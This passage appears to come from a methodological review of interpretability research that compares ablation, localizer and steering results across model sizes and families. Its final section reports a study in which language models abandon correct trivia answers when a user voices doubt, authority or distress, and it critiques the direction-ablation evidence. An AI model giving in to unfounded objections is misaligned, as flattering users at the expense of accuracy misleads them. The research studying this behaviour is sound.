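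The shared facts are easy, since even the smallest model gets them right, and the larger models answer them by a wider margin than the other facts they know. Pythia-6.9B's average margin is 1.10 logits on the shared facts and 0.65 on all the facts it knows. An ablation that lowered every margin by 0.8 would make the model get a fact with the full set's average margin wrong, but not one with the shared facts' average margin. Larger models get a greater number of difficult facts right, but by thin margins, so ablations can more easily destroy accuracy on those facts even if recall is no more concentrated in a few heads.

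Using shared items only partly removes this problem, because larger models may also have wider margins on the same facts. It also limits the comparison to facts that a 160-million-parameter model predicts correctly. Reporting the loss in logits for both sets would help.

The matching rule also affects the trend. Pythia-160M has only 144 heads, so 135 of them is 94% of the total. As shares of all heads, the three counts on the shared facts fall from 94% to 13% to 9%, while the raw counts first fall and then rise.

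Removing the heads of layer 16 in Pythia-6.9B reportedly does 100% damage on the model's 357 known facts, which is hard to believe because removing the heads of any single layer does at most 30% damage on the 84 shared facts. The shared facts are by definition among the 357, so they should be lost too. Either the two conditions differed in some way that Venkatesh does not describe, or one of the figures is wrong. The count of 4 comes from the same condition as the 100%, so it needs checking before anyone uses it to infer a trend.

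The count for Qwen2.5-0.5B has a similar problem. Venkatesh gives it as one in the table and eight in the text. Eight looks more likely. The model knows 267 of the 493 facts (54%), and removing all the heads in layers 0 and 4 leaves 12.7% accuracy. If that is also a percentage of the 493, removing those heads does 77% damage, and it would be odd for a single head to do more.

### A bottleneck in the first layer

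If the count for the smallest Qwen2.5 model is eight, the series is 8, 1, 1 from smallest to largest. Venkatesh calls this drop a phase transition between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, in which factual recall collapses into a single bottleneck. The most important head for facts also moves, from layer 4 in the smallest model to layer 0 in the other two. Ablation in layer 0 does 36.4%, 97.2% and 92.8% damage, from the smallest model to the largest, though the paper's text attributes these figures to ablating one key-value head and the caption attributes them to ablating every head in the layer.

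The top heads for facts and for IOI share a key-value head in both larger models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, head 6 of layer 0 is the top head for both tasks, and in Qwen2.5-7B the top heads are heads 0 and 1 of layer 0. Recalling a capital city and tracking who gave a drink to whom have little in common, so a component whose removal ruins both is more likely to do general processing of the input than to be the circuit for either.

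*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* suggests caution about ablations in the first layer. In OLMo, removing five layer-0 heads that looked important for continuing sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday" lowered accuracy by 80.5 percentage points, while removing five random layer-0 heads lowered it by 57.5 points on average. Venkatesh's controls removed heads from other layers, so they don't show whether the other key-value heads in layer 0 of Qwen2.5 matter just as much.

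A single random control can also mislead. In Pythia-1B, Xu removed one random set of heads from the layers that contain induction heads, and induction accuracy rose from 4% to 36%. With eight other random sets, accuracy ranged from 0.65% to 28.3%.

The move from layer 4 to layer 0 might not be an effect of size. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model six times on the same task, changing only the training seed, and the important heads were in different places each time. In one run, the task depended mainly on four heads in the first layer, and removing all 32 heads in the last two layers had little effect. In another, removing four heads from those last two layers cut accuracy by about half. Qwen2.5 has only one training run per size, so its results could vary with the seed in the same way.

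### Separating size from family

Venkatesh's broader claim compares the effect of size with the effect of the attention design. Suppose the number of heads $c$ needed for 80% damage follows

$$\log c = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log N + \beta_2 G + \beta_3 F$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $G$ is 1 for models with grouped-query attention and 0 for the others, and $F$ is 1 for Qwen2.5 and 0 for Pythia. The coefficient $\beta_3$ stands for everything else that sets the families apart. In all six models $G$ equals $F$, so the data can only reveal the sum $\beta_2 + \beta_3$. Testing more sizes of Pythia and Qwen2.5 would sharpen the estimate of that sum without splitting it.

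Venkatesh concedes that the families also differ in data, tokenizer and training recipe, and that isolating the effect of the attention design would require matched models trained with and without it. Pythia was trained on about 300 billion tokens and Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion, according to the Qwen2.5 technical report. In the factual-recall test, Pythia completed sentences while Qwen2.5 answered questions, and each family had a different set of shared facts.

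Even taking the counts at face value, architecture doesn't always have a larger effect than size. For the facts each model knows, Pythia's count changes by a factor of 34 between its smallest and largest models, while the ratio between the two families at about 7 billion parameters is only 4 to 1, or 4 to 7 when counted in query heads.

It is still plausible that shared keys and values concentrate a capability. *Through the Bottleneck (2026)* examines a model with multi-head latent attention, which compresses a layer's keys and values into one shared representation. All five induction heads it reports are in layer 12, and the paper hypothesizes that the shared representation is the reason. However, it also lacks a matched model with standard attention for comparison.

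### Three models with about a billion parameters

Another way to separate the effects of size and architecture is to compare models of similar size from different families. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* compares Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters on each token. All three models received the same prompts, in which every word was a single token for each model. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after mean ablation.

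| Task | Heads removed | Pythia-1B | OLMo-1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| IOI | Five name-mover heads | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| IOI | Five S-inhibition heads | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| Greater-Than | Five heads that attend to the starting year | −69 | −1 | −5 |

All three models score the right name above the wrong one on nearly every IOI prompt, and all three reach 99.6% accuracy on Greater-Than. Removing the previous-token heads destroys IOI performance in Pythia but improves it in OLMoE. On Greater-Than, removing the same number of heads, chosen by the same rule, lowers accuracy by 69 points in Pythia and by less than one in OLMo. OLMo also loses 2.0 of its 5.0 logits, a loss that accuracy doesn't measure. Someone who compared Pythia-1B with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo could easily mistake a difference like this for an effect of size.

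Comparing these models doesn't isolate a cause either. OLMo and OLMoE had similar training data, so they differ mostly in design, but Pythia differs from them in both data and design, and there is only one training run of each model. The size of the disagreement also depends on the task. On induction, Xu found that removing three or four heads reduced accuracy in all three models from between 1% and 4.8% to 0.25% or less.

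### Steering methods in 36 models

Steering, in which researchers change a model's activations to produce a behaviour, has been tested on many more models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Two of the methods are meant to make a model do a task, such as naming a country's capital, without the examples it would normally see in the prompt. A task vector is the state of one layer on a prompt with examples, and researchers copy it into the same layer on a prompt without them. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected heads, and researchers add it to the residual stream.

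Task vectors recovered at least 90% of the model's five-example accuracy in 35% of model-task combinations. Function vectors did so in 20% with the usual settings and in 52% after a search for better ones.

Da Silva and colleagues looked for a pattern in the number of layers, attention heads and key-value heads, among other features, and found none. Size showed a little more regularity, as all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters worked reasonably well with task vectors. But the models also differed in training data and methods, so the larger sample still doesn't separate the effect of size from the effects of other factors.

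One of their examples is Mistral-v0.3 7B, which uses grouped-query attention. Its function vector for the country-capital task had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of the model's heads. Steering tests whether a set of heads is enough to produce a behaviour, while ablation tests whether the model needs them, so the two methods may give different head counts. Still, if sharing keys and values between heads reliably concentrated factual recall in one or two of them, a vector built from hundreds shouldn't work so much better.

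## Removing the same share of neurons in 17 models from 0.6 to 72 billion parameters

The question of what counts as one head complicated Venkatesh's comparison of Pythia and Qwen2.5. Neurons make such comparisons easier because every transformer has thousands of them in each feed-forward block, so a researcher can remove the same share, say 0.1%, from models of almost any size or design. The hard part is choosing which neurons to remove. One common method comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to find the parts of the brain that handle language.

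### A method from brain imaging

To find the brain's language network, neuroscientists record a person's brain activity while they read both sentences and lists of made-up words. Regions that respond more to the sentences are candidates for the network. The lists control for what the two conditions have in common, such as looking at letters. Researchers call this kind of comparison a localizer.

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues applied the method to language models in *The LLM Language Network* (2024). They selected the units whose activations differed most between sentences and lists of non-words. Setting those units to zero made the models worse at language tasks. The selected units also predicted recordings of brain activity better than random units did, and the researchers concluded that they had found a language network in the models. Their results for reasoning were mixed.

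Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, set out the procedure step by step. They record the output of every transformer block on every prompt and average it over the tokens, which leaves one value per unit and prompt. If there are $n_P$ prompts of the kind of interest and $n_N$ control prompts, a unit's score is

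$$t = \frac{\bar a_P - \bar a_N}{\sqrt{s_P^2/n_P + s_N^2/n_N}}$$

where $\bar a$ is the unit's average value on each kind of prompt and $s^2$ its variance. They rank all units by $t$, zero the top 1% and compare the damage with that from zeroing a random 1%.

These units are the numbers that each block passes to the next, not the neurons inside the feed-forward blocks. GPT-2 small has 9,216 of these units (12 blocks times a width of 768) and 36,864 neurons, so removing 1% can mean 92 units or 369 neurons. Zeroing a neuron removes only what that neuron would have added, whereas zeroing a unit erases everything the earlier layers added to that coordinate of the residual stream.

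A localizer that selects a fixed share of units, such as the top 1%, will select that many even if no unit distinguishes sentences from non-words. Because the researcher sets the share in advance, the method can't show whether a capability occupies a larger share of a large model than of a small one.

### Outlier units

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, doubt that the zeroed units form a language network. Some units have values up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and a method that selects units by differences in activation is likely to pick them. Models depend so heavily on these outliers that coarsely rounding their values can ruin performance. Zeroing them might therefore harm language only because it harms the model's performance in general.

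*The Communication Map of a Transformer* tested how much harm a few outliers can do by deleting, at every layer, the two coordinates of the residual stream with the largest activations. The loss on ordinary text rose by 4.2 nats in GPT-2 small and by 8.4 in Pythia-6.9B, where two coordinates are 0.05% of the stream's width. A nat is a unit of loss based on natural logarithms, and a rise of 8.4 nats divides the typical probability of the right next token by about 4,400. Deleting two random directions never raised the loss by more than 0.2 nats.

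The damage grows with size in Pythia, from 2.4 nats at 160 million parameters to 6.9 at 2.8 billion and 8.4 at 6.9 billion. In GPT-2 it rises from 4.2 nats in the small model to 5.1 in the medium, then falls to 1.8 in the large. A localizer that happened to select these coordinates in every Pythia model could produce a clear size trend that wasn't specific to language.

Using the $t$ score partly addresses the objection, because making all of a unit's values 20 times larger multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally and leaves the score unchanged. A unit therefore can't reach the top 1% just because its values are large. But an outlier that responds consistently to the contrast can still reach it, and comparing the damage with that from ablating random units would not reveal the problem. A better check is to test whether the ablation leaves intact some other ability that also depends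 on the outliers.

### Chinese and English neurons

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, used one language as the check on another. They studied 17 models from five families and looked for neurons that matter more for Chinese or for English. Instead of comparing activity, they scored each neuron by

$$\text{score}_j = \text{average of } \left|\,a_j \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_j}\,\right|$$

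where $a_j$ is the neuron's activation and $L$ the model's loss in predicting the next token. The product is a linear estimate of how much the loss would change if the neuron were zero, so the ranking anticipates the ablation itself. They had 44 sentences in each language with matching meanings. They chose the neurons on 32 of these and measured the damage on the other 12, with an equal number of random neurons as a control.

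Let $h_T(A)$ be the rise in loss on language $T$ after the ablation of neurons selected for language $A$. The selectivity of each set is then

$$s_{zh} = h_{zh}(zh) - h_{en}(zh), \qquad s_{en} = h_{en}(en) - h_{zh}(en)$$

A positive value means the ablation hurts the targeted language more than the other. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, removing Chinese-selective neurons raised the loss on one pair of sentences by 10.7 nats per token in Chinese and 0.5 in English. The table gives the averages for all 17 models, ordered by size within each family. Asterisks mark the English values whose 95% interval lies above zero.

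| Family | Billions of parameters | Chinese selectivity | English selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14, 32 | 3.3, 2.8, 3.2, 1.9, 1.0, 2.8 | 0.7*, 0.0, 0.2, −0.5, 0.1, 3.7* |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 | 2.3 | 0.5* |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 1, 3, 8, 70 | 6.0, 8.2, 9.8, 8.8 | −1.0, −1.5, −0.7, −4.2 |
| Phi | 3.8, 14 | 9.1, 4.6 | 0.2, −0.7 |
| Mistral | 8, 24 | 6.8, 7.5 | 1.1*, −1.0 |
| Gemma 2 | 9, 27 | 4.6, 7.1 | 0.2, 0.3* |

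To get the intervals, Wu and colleagues drew new samples from the 12 test sentences 3,000 times, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the selectivity each time. The intervals reflect how much the test sentences vary, but not how much the result would change with different sentences for choosing the neurons or with another training run.

Chinese selectivity is above zero in all 17 models. English selectivity is above zero in five, and in the other 12 the interval includes zero. The sum of the two is positive in every model. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that each ablation affects its target language more, even in the 12 models where English selectivity alone doesn't show it.

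The imbalance might come more from how fragile each language is than from which neurons were removed. Suppose any such ablation raises the loss by $f$ nats more in Chinese than in English, and that choosing the neurons for a given language shifts the difference by $s$ nats towards that language. Then $s_{zh} = s + f$ and $s_{en} = s - f$. For Llama-3.1-70B, where $s_{zh} = 8.8$ and $s_{en} = -4.2$, this gives $s = 2.3$ and $f = 6.5$, so most of the Chinese selectivity would come from general fragility. This is only one possible reading, but it would explain why removing that model's "English" neurons raised the loss more in Chinese than in English.

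### Family matters more than size

The correlation between Chinese selectivity and the logarithm of model size, calculated from the 17 values in the table, is 0.04. The correlation is 0.01 for the sum of the two selectivities, in which $f$ cancels out.

Within model families, Chinese selectivity rises with size over some ranges and falls over others. In Qwen3, it falls from 3.3 to 1.0 between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, then returns to 2.8 at 32 billion. In Llama, it rises from 6.0 to 9.8 between 1 and 8 billion and is slightly lower at 70 billion. Researchers could therefore have concluded that larger models separate their languages less if they had tested only Qwen3 up to 14 billion parameters, or more if they had tested only Llama up to 8 billion.

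Differences between families are much clearer. All seven Qwen models score between 1.0 and 3.3, and the other ten models score between 4.6 and 9.8. Qwen models may score lower because they saw more Chinese in training and use more of the same neurons for both languages, but the audit doesn't test this. The Qwen models are also base models, while all the others except Phi-4 were trained further to follow instructions.

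Wu and colleagues attribute the pattern in the English results to differences between individual models rather than to scale. Three of the five largest models pass, compared with two of the 12 smaller ones, but a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 12% of the time. The values are also erratic, with 3.7 in Qwen3-32B, 0.5 in Qwen2.5-72B and −4.2 in Llama-3.1-70B.

The small and large models also differ in numerical precision, because Wu and colleagues ran models with 24 billion parameters or more in 8-bit or 4-bit form to save memory. 8-bit and 16-bit versions of Qwen3-32B gave similar results in their experiments on steering and on number neurons, but Wu and colleagues report no such check for the language ablations.

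### Changing the ranking and the share

Wu and colleagues also repeated the experiment on nine of the models, this time choosing neurons by how much more strongly they fire for one language than for the other. Chinese selectivity was above zero in seven of the nine models, the exceptions being two Qwen models, and English selectivity was also above zero in seven. They describe this as a reversal of the asymmetry between the languages, but by these counts the asymmetry disappears.

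The two rankings can disagree because a neuron can fire strongly without affecting the output much. A neuron with an activation of 10 and a gradient of 0.001 has an estimated effect of 0.01 nats, while one with an activation of 0.5 and a gradient of 0.4 has an estimated effect of 0.2. The first would rank higher by activity and the second by attribution.

The share of neurons removed mattered less, as Chinese selectivity stayed stable when that share rose from 0.05% to 1% of all neurons (roughly 1,200 to 24,000 neurons in Qwen2.5-72B). Most of the selectivity therefore probably comes from the highest-ranked neurons, although the losses in both languages could have grown together without changing the difference. Wu and colleagues do not state which share their main results use. They used only zero ablation, and list mean ablation and more test sentences among the checks still to do.

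Choosing what to remove by estimated harm does not guarantee the intended kind of harm. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports attempts to make seven models produce speech like that of people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. Zeroing the 1% of weights in each matrix with the largest product of weight and gradient succeeded in 2 of 42 attempts. A search that removed attention heads, guided by a classifier trained on patients' speech, succeeded in 38. However, lesions meant to imitate one of two specific types of aphasia produced that type in only 1 of 184 scored answers to new prompts. The lesions damaged language generally, and the specific pattern was mostly limited to the prompt used in the search.

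### A size trend from an unequal dose

In the audit's main experiment, which was on steering, Wu and colleagues took the average residual stream on sentences about a concept, such as Paris, and subtracted the average on neutral sentences. They then added a fixed multiple of this difference to each model's activations. In Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, this raised the probability of words related to the concept more in each larger model, much as it would if steerability emerged with scale.

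With the fixed multiple, the length of the added vector varied from 12% to 27% of the length of the residual stream, with no clear relation to model size. Wu and colleagues then scaled the vector to the length of the stream and used separate concepts to choose the layer and strength for each model. After this change, the effect rose by 0.31 per doubling of model size, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.73. The data therefore no longer show a reliable trend, but a moderate one remains possible.

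They report that the trend disappears after correcting any one of the following, the units, the measure of success, or the choice of layer and strength. Some of the evidence for this is weak, since one interval in the analysis runs from −2.87 to 4.05, which is consistent with a steep trend in either direction.

In the language ablations, the dose is the share of neurons removed. Removing the same share from two models may reduce support for the right answer by different amounts, as removing ten heads did in Gupta and colleagues' Pythia experiments. The audit did not match models by how much damage the ablation caused, so the lack of a size trend applies only to removing equal shares.

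### Social and mathematical reasoning

Jamaa and colleagues tested localizers for abilities other than language in 11 language models and 5 models that also take images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. Their social localizer contrasts ten stories about a character with a false belief with ten about an outdated photograph. Both kinds of story involve a false representation of the world, but only the false-belief stories require reasoning about someone's mind. The mathematical localizer compares 100 sums that use numbers between 100 and 200 to 100 that use numbers up to 20.

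They zeroed the top 1% of units and measured accuracy on three sets of questions about false beliefs and three that test mathematical or visual reasoning. As controls, they zeroed the bottom 1% by $t$ score and 15 random selections of 1%. Removing the top units did not do significantly more harm than the controls on any of the six tests. On MATH, a set of 4,914 mathematics questions, removing the bottom units did significantly more harm than removing the top ones. Removing units chosen by the mathematical localizer also harmed performance on all three sets of false-belief questions more than removing units chosen by the social localizer.

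The scoring formula may help explain the result for the bottom units. Jamaa and colleagues describe these units as the least active, but scores can be negative, so the lowest ones belong to units that respond more to the control prompts. The mathematical localizer uses easy sums as control prompts, and a unit that responds strongly to those may well matter for mathematics. Units with scores near zero would make a better control.

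The statistical tests pool the models, so they can't show whether model size has an effect. A localizer that worked only in the largest models might not stand out in the average.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* reports much more specific damage in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The researchers estimated each neuron's effect by comparing two versions of a problem with different right answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They selected the top 0.1% of neurons for each of 46 tasks and replaced their activations with those from the other version. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on tasks from the same domain and by 2.5% on tasks from other domains. The drops were 32.0% and 3.0% for formal reasoning, which includes arithmetic, and 7.9% and 2.0% for social reasoning.

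Model size is unlikely to explain why the two studies disagree, because the sizes they tested overlap from 24 to 90 billion parameters. The studies differ in almost everything else, including the score, the kind of unit, the share removed, the replacement value and the test questions.

Results from separate studies can't be combined into a trend with model size here. In GPT-2, the neurons for language differ from those for reasoning, but the neurons for the three kinds of reasoning are not distinct from each other. However, GPT-2 can't do the reasoning tasks at all. In five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, Hanna and colleagues found that circuits for two grammar and vocabulary tasks overlap only slightly more (a median of 15%) than a circuit for one of those tasks and a circuit for a reasoning or knowledge task (11%), but they compared connections between components, not neurons. In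 the six largest models, overlap is 12.9% within domains and 3.0% between them.

### Controls for large sets

A random control becomes less useful as the ablated set grows, because a large random set is likely to include important parts. Suppose a capability depends on five heads. A random 1% of the model's heads misses all five about 95% of the time, but a random 20% misses all five only 33% of the time, and a random 43% only 6%.

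Researchers who draw the control from outside the chosen set may not be able to match it by layer. If a layer has $H$ heads and the set contains $k$ of them, only $H-k$ remain for the $k$ controls. When $k$ is more than half of $H$, a layer-matched control must share at least $2k-H$ heads with the chosen set. This is why *The Communication Map of a Transformer* has no separate layer-matched control for its set of 443 of the 1,024 heads in Pythia-2.8B.

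The choice of control can reverse a comparison between model sizes. In Pythia-160M, the corresponding set has 25 of the 144 heads, and removing it destroys 86.2% of the model's gain on repeated text. Removing a layer-matched control set destroys 27.4%, and removing a control set matched only by number destroys 6.9%. In Pythia-2.8B, removing the layer-matched control does nearly as much damage as removing the original set, and removing the number-matched control does hardly any. The effect is therefore larger in the small model after subtracting the layer-matched control (58.8 points versus 6.6), but larger in the large model after subtracting the number-matched control (94.2 versus 79.3). Neither comparison is fair, because the layer-matched control in Pythia-2.8B contains half of the original set, and the number-matched control has to come mostly from different layers.

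The effects of removing random sets of neurons can vary as much as those of removing the random sets of heads that Xu tested. Removing 300 selected neurons from Pythia-160M, less than 1% of the model's neurons, destroyed 4.2% of the gain. Removing five random sets, each with as many neurons in each layer as the selected set, destroyed a median of 0.9%, but one of them destroyed 17.9%.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* compares domains, so neurons selected for one ability serve as a control for those selected for another, without relying on random draws. The sets are the same size, come from the same selection method and, apart from some early-layer language neurons, lie mostly in the same middle and late layers. If removing the arithmetic neurons harms arithmetic but not social reasoning, general damage to the model can't be the main cause.

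## An ablation that changed one model and not two others: giving in to a user's doubt

Wu and colleagues tested each of their models separately, and the interval for English selectivity excluded zero in only some of them. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) also got mixed results, with a different kind of ablation, in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*. They studied what models do when a user objects to a correct answer. In three models, they removed a single direction that seemed to separate giving in from holding firm. The 7-billion-parameter model then gave in less often, and the interval for this change excluded zero. The intervals for the 1.5-billion and 8-billion-parameter models included zero.

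The results don't show that the ablation did more in the 7B model than in the 1.5B model from the same family, so they don't establish that the direction gains a causal role as models grow.

### Correct answers under pushback

Giving in to an unfounded objection is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. Aamir and Bin Adil put 568 trivia questions to eight instruction-tuned models, five from Qwen2.5 and three from Llama. The model answered, the user objected, and the model answered again. The objection took one of four forms, which were plain doubt ("Are you certain about that?"), a claim to authority, an expression of distress and an appeal to what other people think. Each form had five wordings, and all the models saw the same wording for a given question and form.

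A conversation counts as a flip if the model first answers correctly and then commits to a wrong answer, and as a hold if its second answer is still right. If the model withdraws its answer without giving another, the conversation counts as abandonment, which the researchers report separately. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, graded the conversations. It agreed with one of the researchers on 81% of 200 conversations, but these all came from the 1.5B Qwen and 1B Llama models, so the result is little evidence of how well it graded the larger ones.

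Flip rates don't rise or fall steadily with model size. In Qwen2.5 the rate rises from 17.9% at 0.5 billion parameters to 31.0% at 1.5 billion, then falls to 15.1% at 14 billion. Each rate covers only the questions that the model first got right, so the larger models are also tested on harder questions, as in Venkatesh's test of factual recall. Even on shared questions, *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out, a model may flip less only because the right answer started with a larger lead over the wrong one.

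Objections can also help by prompting a model to correct a wrong answer. Aamir and Bin Adil predicted that models of every size would be more likely to abandon a right answer than to correct a wrong one. That was true of the small models, but the ratio of the first rate to the second fell from 5.0 to 0.7 across the Qwen sizes and from 3.6 to 1.0 across the Llama sizes.

### Searching for a direction

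To find a direction, the researchers recorded the residual stream at the last token before the second answer. They used only matched questions, meaning those on which the model flipped under at least one kind of objection and held under at least one other. For each matched question $q$, they subtracted the average activations of the holds from those of the flips, and then averaged over all $Q$ questions:

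$$v = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\left(\bar h_q^{\text{flip}} - \bar h_q^{\text{hold}}\right)$$

Comparing conversations about the same question should keep the direction from merely separating easy questions from hard ones.

A conversation's score is the component of its activations along $v$. If flips tend to score higher than holds, the direction carries some information about whether the model is about to give in. The usual measure of this is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen flip scores higher than a randomly chosen hold. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every flip scores higher than every hold.

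The researchers scored each question with a direction fitted to all the others, because an earlier study of two small models had shown how misleading it can be to test a direction on the data used to fit it. In that study, Aamir and Bin Adil's *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a direction fitted to 52 conversations reached an AUROC of 0.81 on those same conversations but only 0.53 on questions left out of the fit. With 1,536 numbers per conversation and only 52 conversations, it is easy to find a direction that separates any two groups.

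Before collecting data for the larger study, they registered two conditions for a usable direction. Its AUROC had to be at least 0.70, and it had to exceed a threshold from a permutation null, which shows how well the method does on meaningless labels. They shuffled the flip and hold labels within each question, repeated the whole procedure 20 times, and set the threshold at the mean AUROC plus two standard deviations.

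| Model | Flip rate | Matched questions | AUROC | Permutation threshold | Usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 17.9% | 17 | 0.678 | 0.686 | no |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 31.0% | 61 | 0.632 | 0.580 | no |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 23.7% | 66 | 0.617 | 0.572 | no |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.3% | 75 | 0.778 | 0.574 | yes |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15.1% | 61 | 0.720 | 0.618 | yes |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.6% | 84 | 0.569 | 0.559 | no |
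| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.2% | 84 | 0.655 | 0.603 | no |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.9% | 84 | 0.710 | 0.602 | yes |

Only the three models with at least 7 billion parameters pass. However, seven of the eight models score above their permutation threshold, so most of the smaller ones also have a weak signal. In Llama the score rises gradually with size, while in Qwen it jumps between 3B and 7B and then falls at 14B.

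Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B exceed the threshold by only 0.010 and 0.020, and the paper gives no intervals for the AUROCs. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.582 in the earlier study and 0.632 in this one, which used more questions and more wordings. If those changes can move a score by 0.05, a margin of 0.01 is weak evidence that a model passes.

As a positive control, the researchers used the same procedure to separate prompts that contain an objection from prompts that don't. It scored 1.000 in every model, and they take this as evidence that the low scores occurred because there really was no usable direction to find. But this difference is very easy to detect, since the prompts with an objection contain an extra turn. The control therefore shows that the procedure isn't broken, but not that it would detect a subtler signal.

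Another weakness of the matched questions is that each appears only once with each kind of objection, so a flip and a hold on the same question always involve different kinds. The direction could partly detect the kind of objection instead of the model's response to it. The three models that pass are also among the four in which plain doubt and distress differ most in how often they cause flips, which is where such a detector would score best. Aamir and Bin Adil tried to rule this out by fitting a separate direction within each kind of objection. These directions were all positively aligned with one another, though in Qwen2.5-7B some were only weakly aligned (the cosines ranged from 0.10 to 0.50, where 1 means the same direction).

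### Removing the direction

If $\hat v$ is $v$ scaled to length 1, directional ablation turns the activations $h$ into

$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v$$

The researchers applied this at three points in every layer, so that no part of the model could write along the direction. The formula is a form of zero ablation. The equivalent of mean ablation, which *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) uses, subtracts only the deviation from the average $\mu$:

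$$h' = h - \big((h-\mu)\cdot\hat v\big)\,\hat v$$

If the component is 3.0 in one conversation and 2.0 on average, the first formula sets it to 0 and the second sets it to 2.0. As with a head's output, zero may be close to the average in one model and far from it in another.

All the ablations used questions held out from fitting the directions, and counted only those that the model first answered correctly both with and without the ablation. For Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B, the rates after ablation below are the earlier rates plus the reported changes.

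| Model | AUROC | Questions | Flip rate before | Flip rate after | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 97 | 24.0% | 21.9% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 150 | 17.8% | 13.0% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 177 | 21.2% | 22.6% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |

With four conversations per question, Qwen2.5-7B went from about 107 flips to 78 in 600 conversations. Abandonment hardly changed, so where the model no longer flipped, it mostly kept its right answer instead of withdrawing it. Still, almost three quarters of the flips remained.

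The intervals come from resampling whole questions, because the four conversations about a question are not independent. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that accounting for such groups made the standard error up to three times as large.

Aamir and Bin Adil ablated the failed direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B as a negative control. They argue that if removing any direction disturbed a model enough to change its flip rate, the rate would have changed there too. But a control in one model can't show how easily another is disturbed. Removing random directions from Qwen2.5-7B would be a better test, but the paper doesn't report one.

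The ablation might also make Qwen2.5-7B less willing to accept corrections when it is wrong. The results can't rule this out, because they include only questions that the model first answered correctly. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) reports a side effect of this kind in another model. Steering Llama-3-8B-Instruct along a direction meant to reduce sycophancy also made it agree less with true statements, such as that the Earth is round.

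### Comparing the effects directly

To find out whether the ablation did more in the 7B model than in the 1.5B model, one has to estimate the difference between the two effects. Altman and Bland (2003), in *Interaction revisited*, describe a way to do this from published intervals. A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide, which gives a standard error of 2.04 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 1.81 for Qwen2.5-7B. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, their variances add up:

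$$d = -4.8 - (-2.1) = -2.7, \qquad SE(d) = \sqrt{2.04^2 + 1.81^2} = 2.73$$

The 95% interval for the difference is $-2.7 \pm 1.96 \times 2.73$, or roughly −8 to +3 points, where a negative difference means that the flip rate fell more in the larger model. If the ablation had the same effect in both models, a difference at least this large would turn up about a third of the time. This is not enough evidence to conclude that the two sizes differ, and concluding that they respond alike would take an equivalence test.

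Gelman (2005), in *the difference*, describes the general mistake as comparing a significant effect with a non-significant one and explaining the difference between them without testing it. In an example from Altman and Bland, hormone replacement therapy reduced the risk of fractures by a significant 33% in younger women and a non-significant 12% in older women, but the two reductions did not differ significantly from each other (P = 0.2). The mistake can arise even when two effects are exactly equal. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) illustrates this with two groups that have the same average but different amounts of variation.

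Comparing separate conclusions instead of testing whether the effects differ is also very common. According to *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences*, only 29% of the studies that could have tested whether a treatment affects males and females differently did so. Most of the others just compared the conclusions for each sex.

The same calculation gives a different result for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The effects in these two models differ by 6.2 points, with an interval of roughly 1 to 11, so the ablations probably had different effects. The models' separate intervals overlap slightly, but Altman and Bland warn against taking overlap as evidence of no difference. Because the models are nearly the same size and come from different families, the difference is not evidence of an effect of scale.

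The independence assumption is doubtful, because all the models drew their questions from the same pool of 568 and every model has the same held-out half. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B must share some questions, and perhaps most of the 97 that the smaller model contributed. If the ablation tends to help both models on the same questions, the errors are positively correlated and the interval above is too wide. Miller gives the standard error for two models tested on the same questions, where $r$ is the correlation between their results:

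$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

With a correlation of 0.3, the interval would run from about −7 to +2 points. It would exclude zero only if the correlation were above 0.75, or higher still if some questions are not shared.

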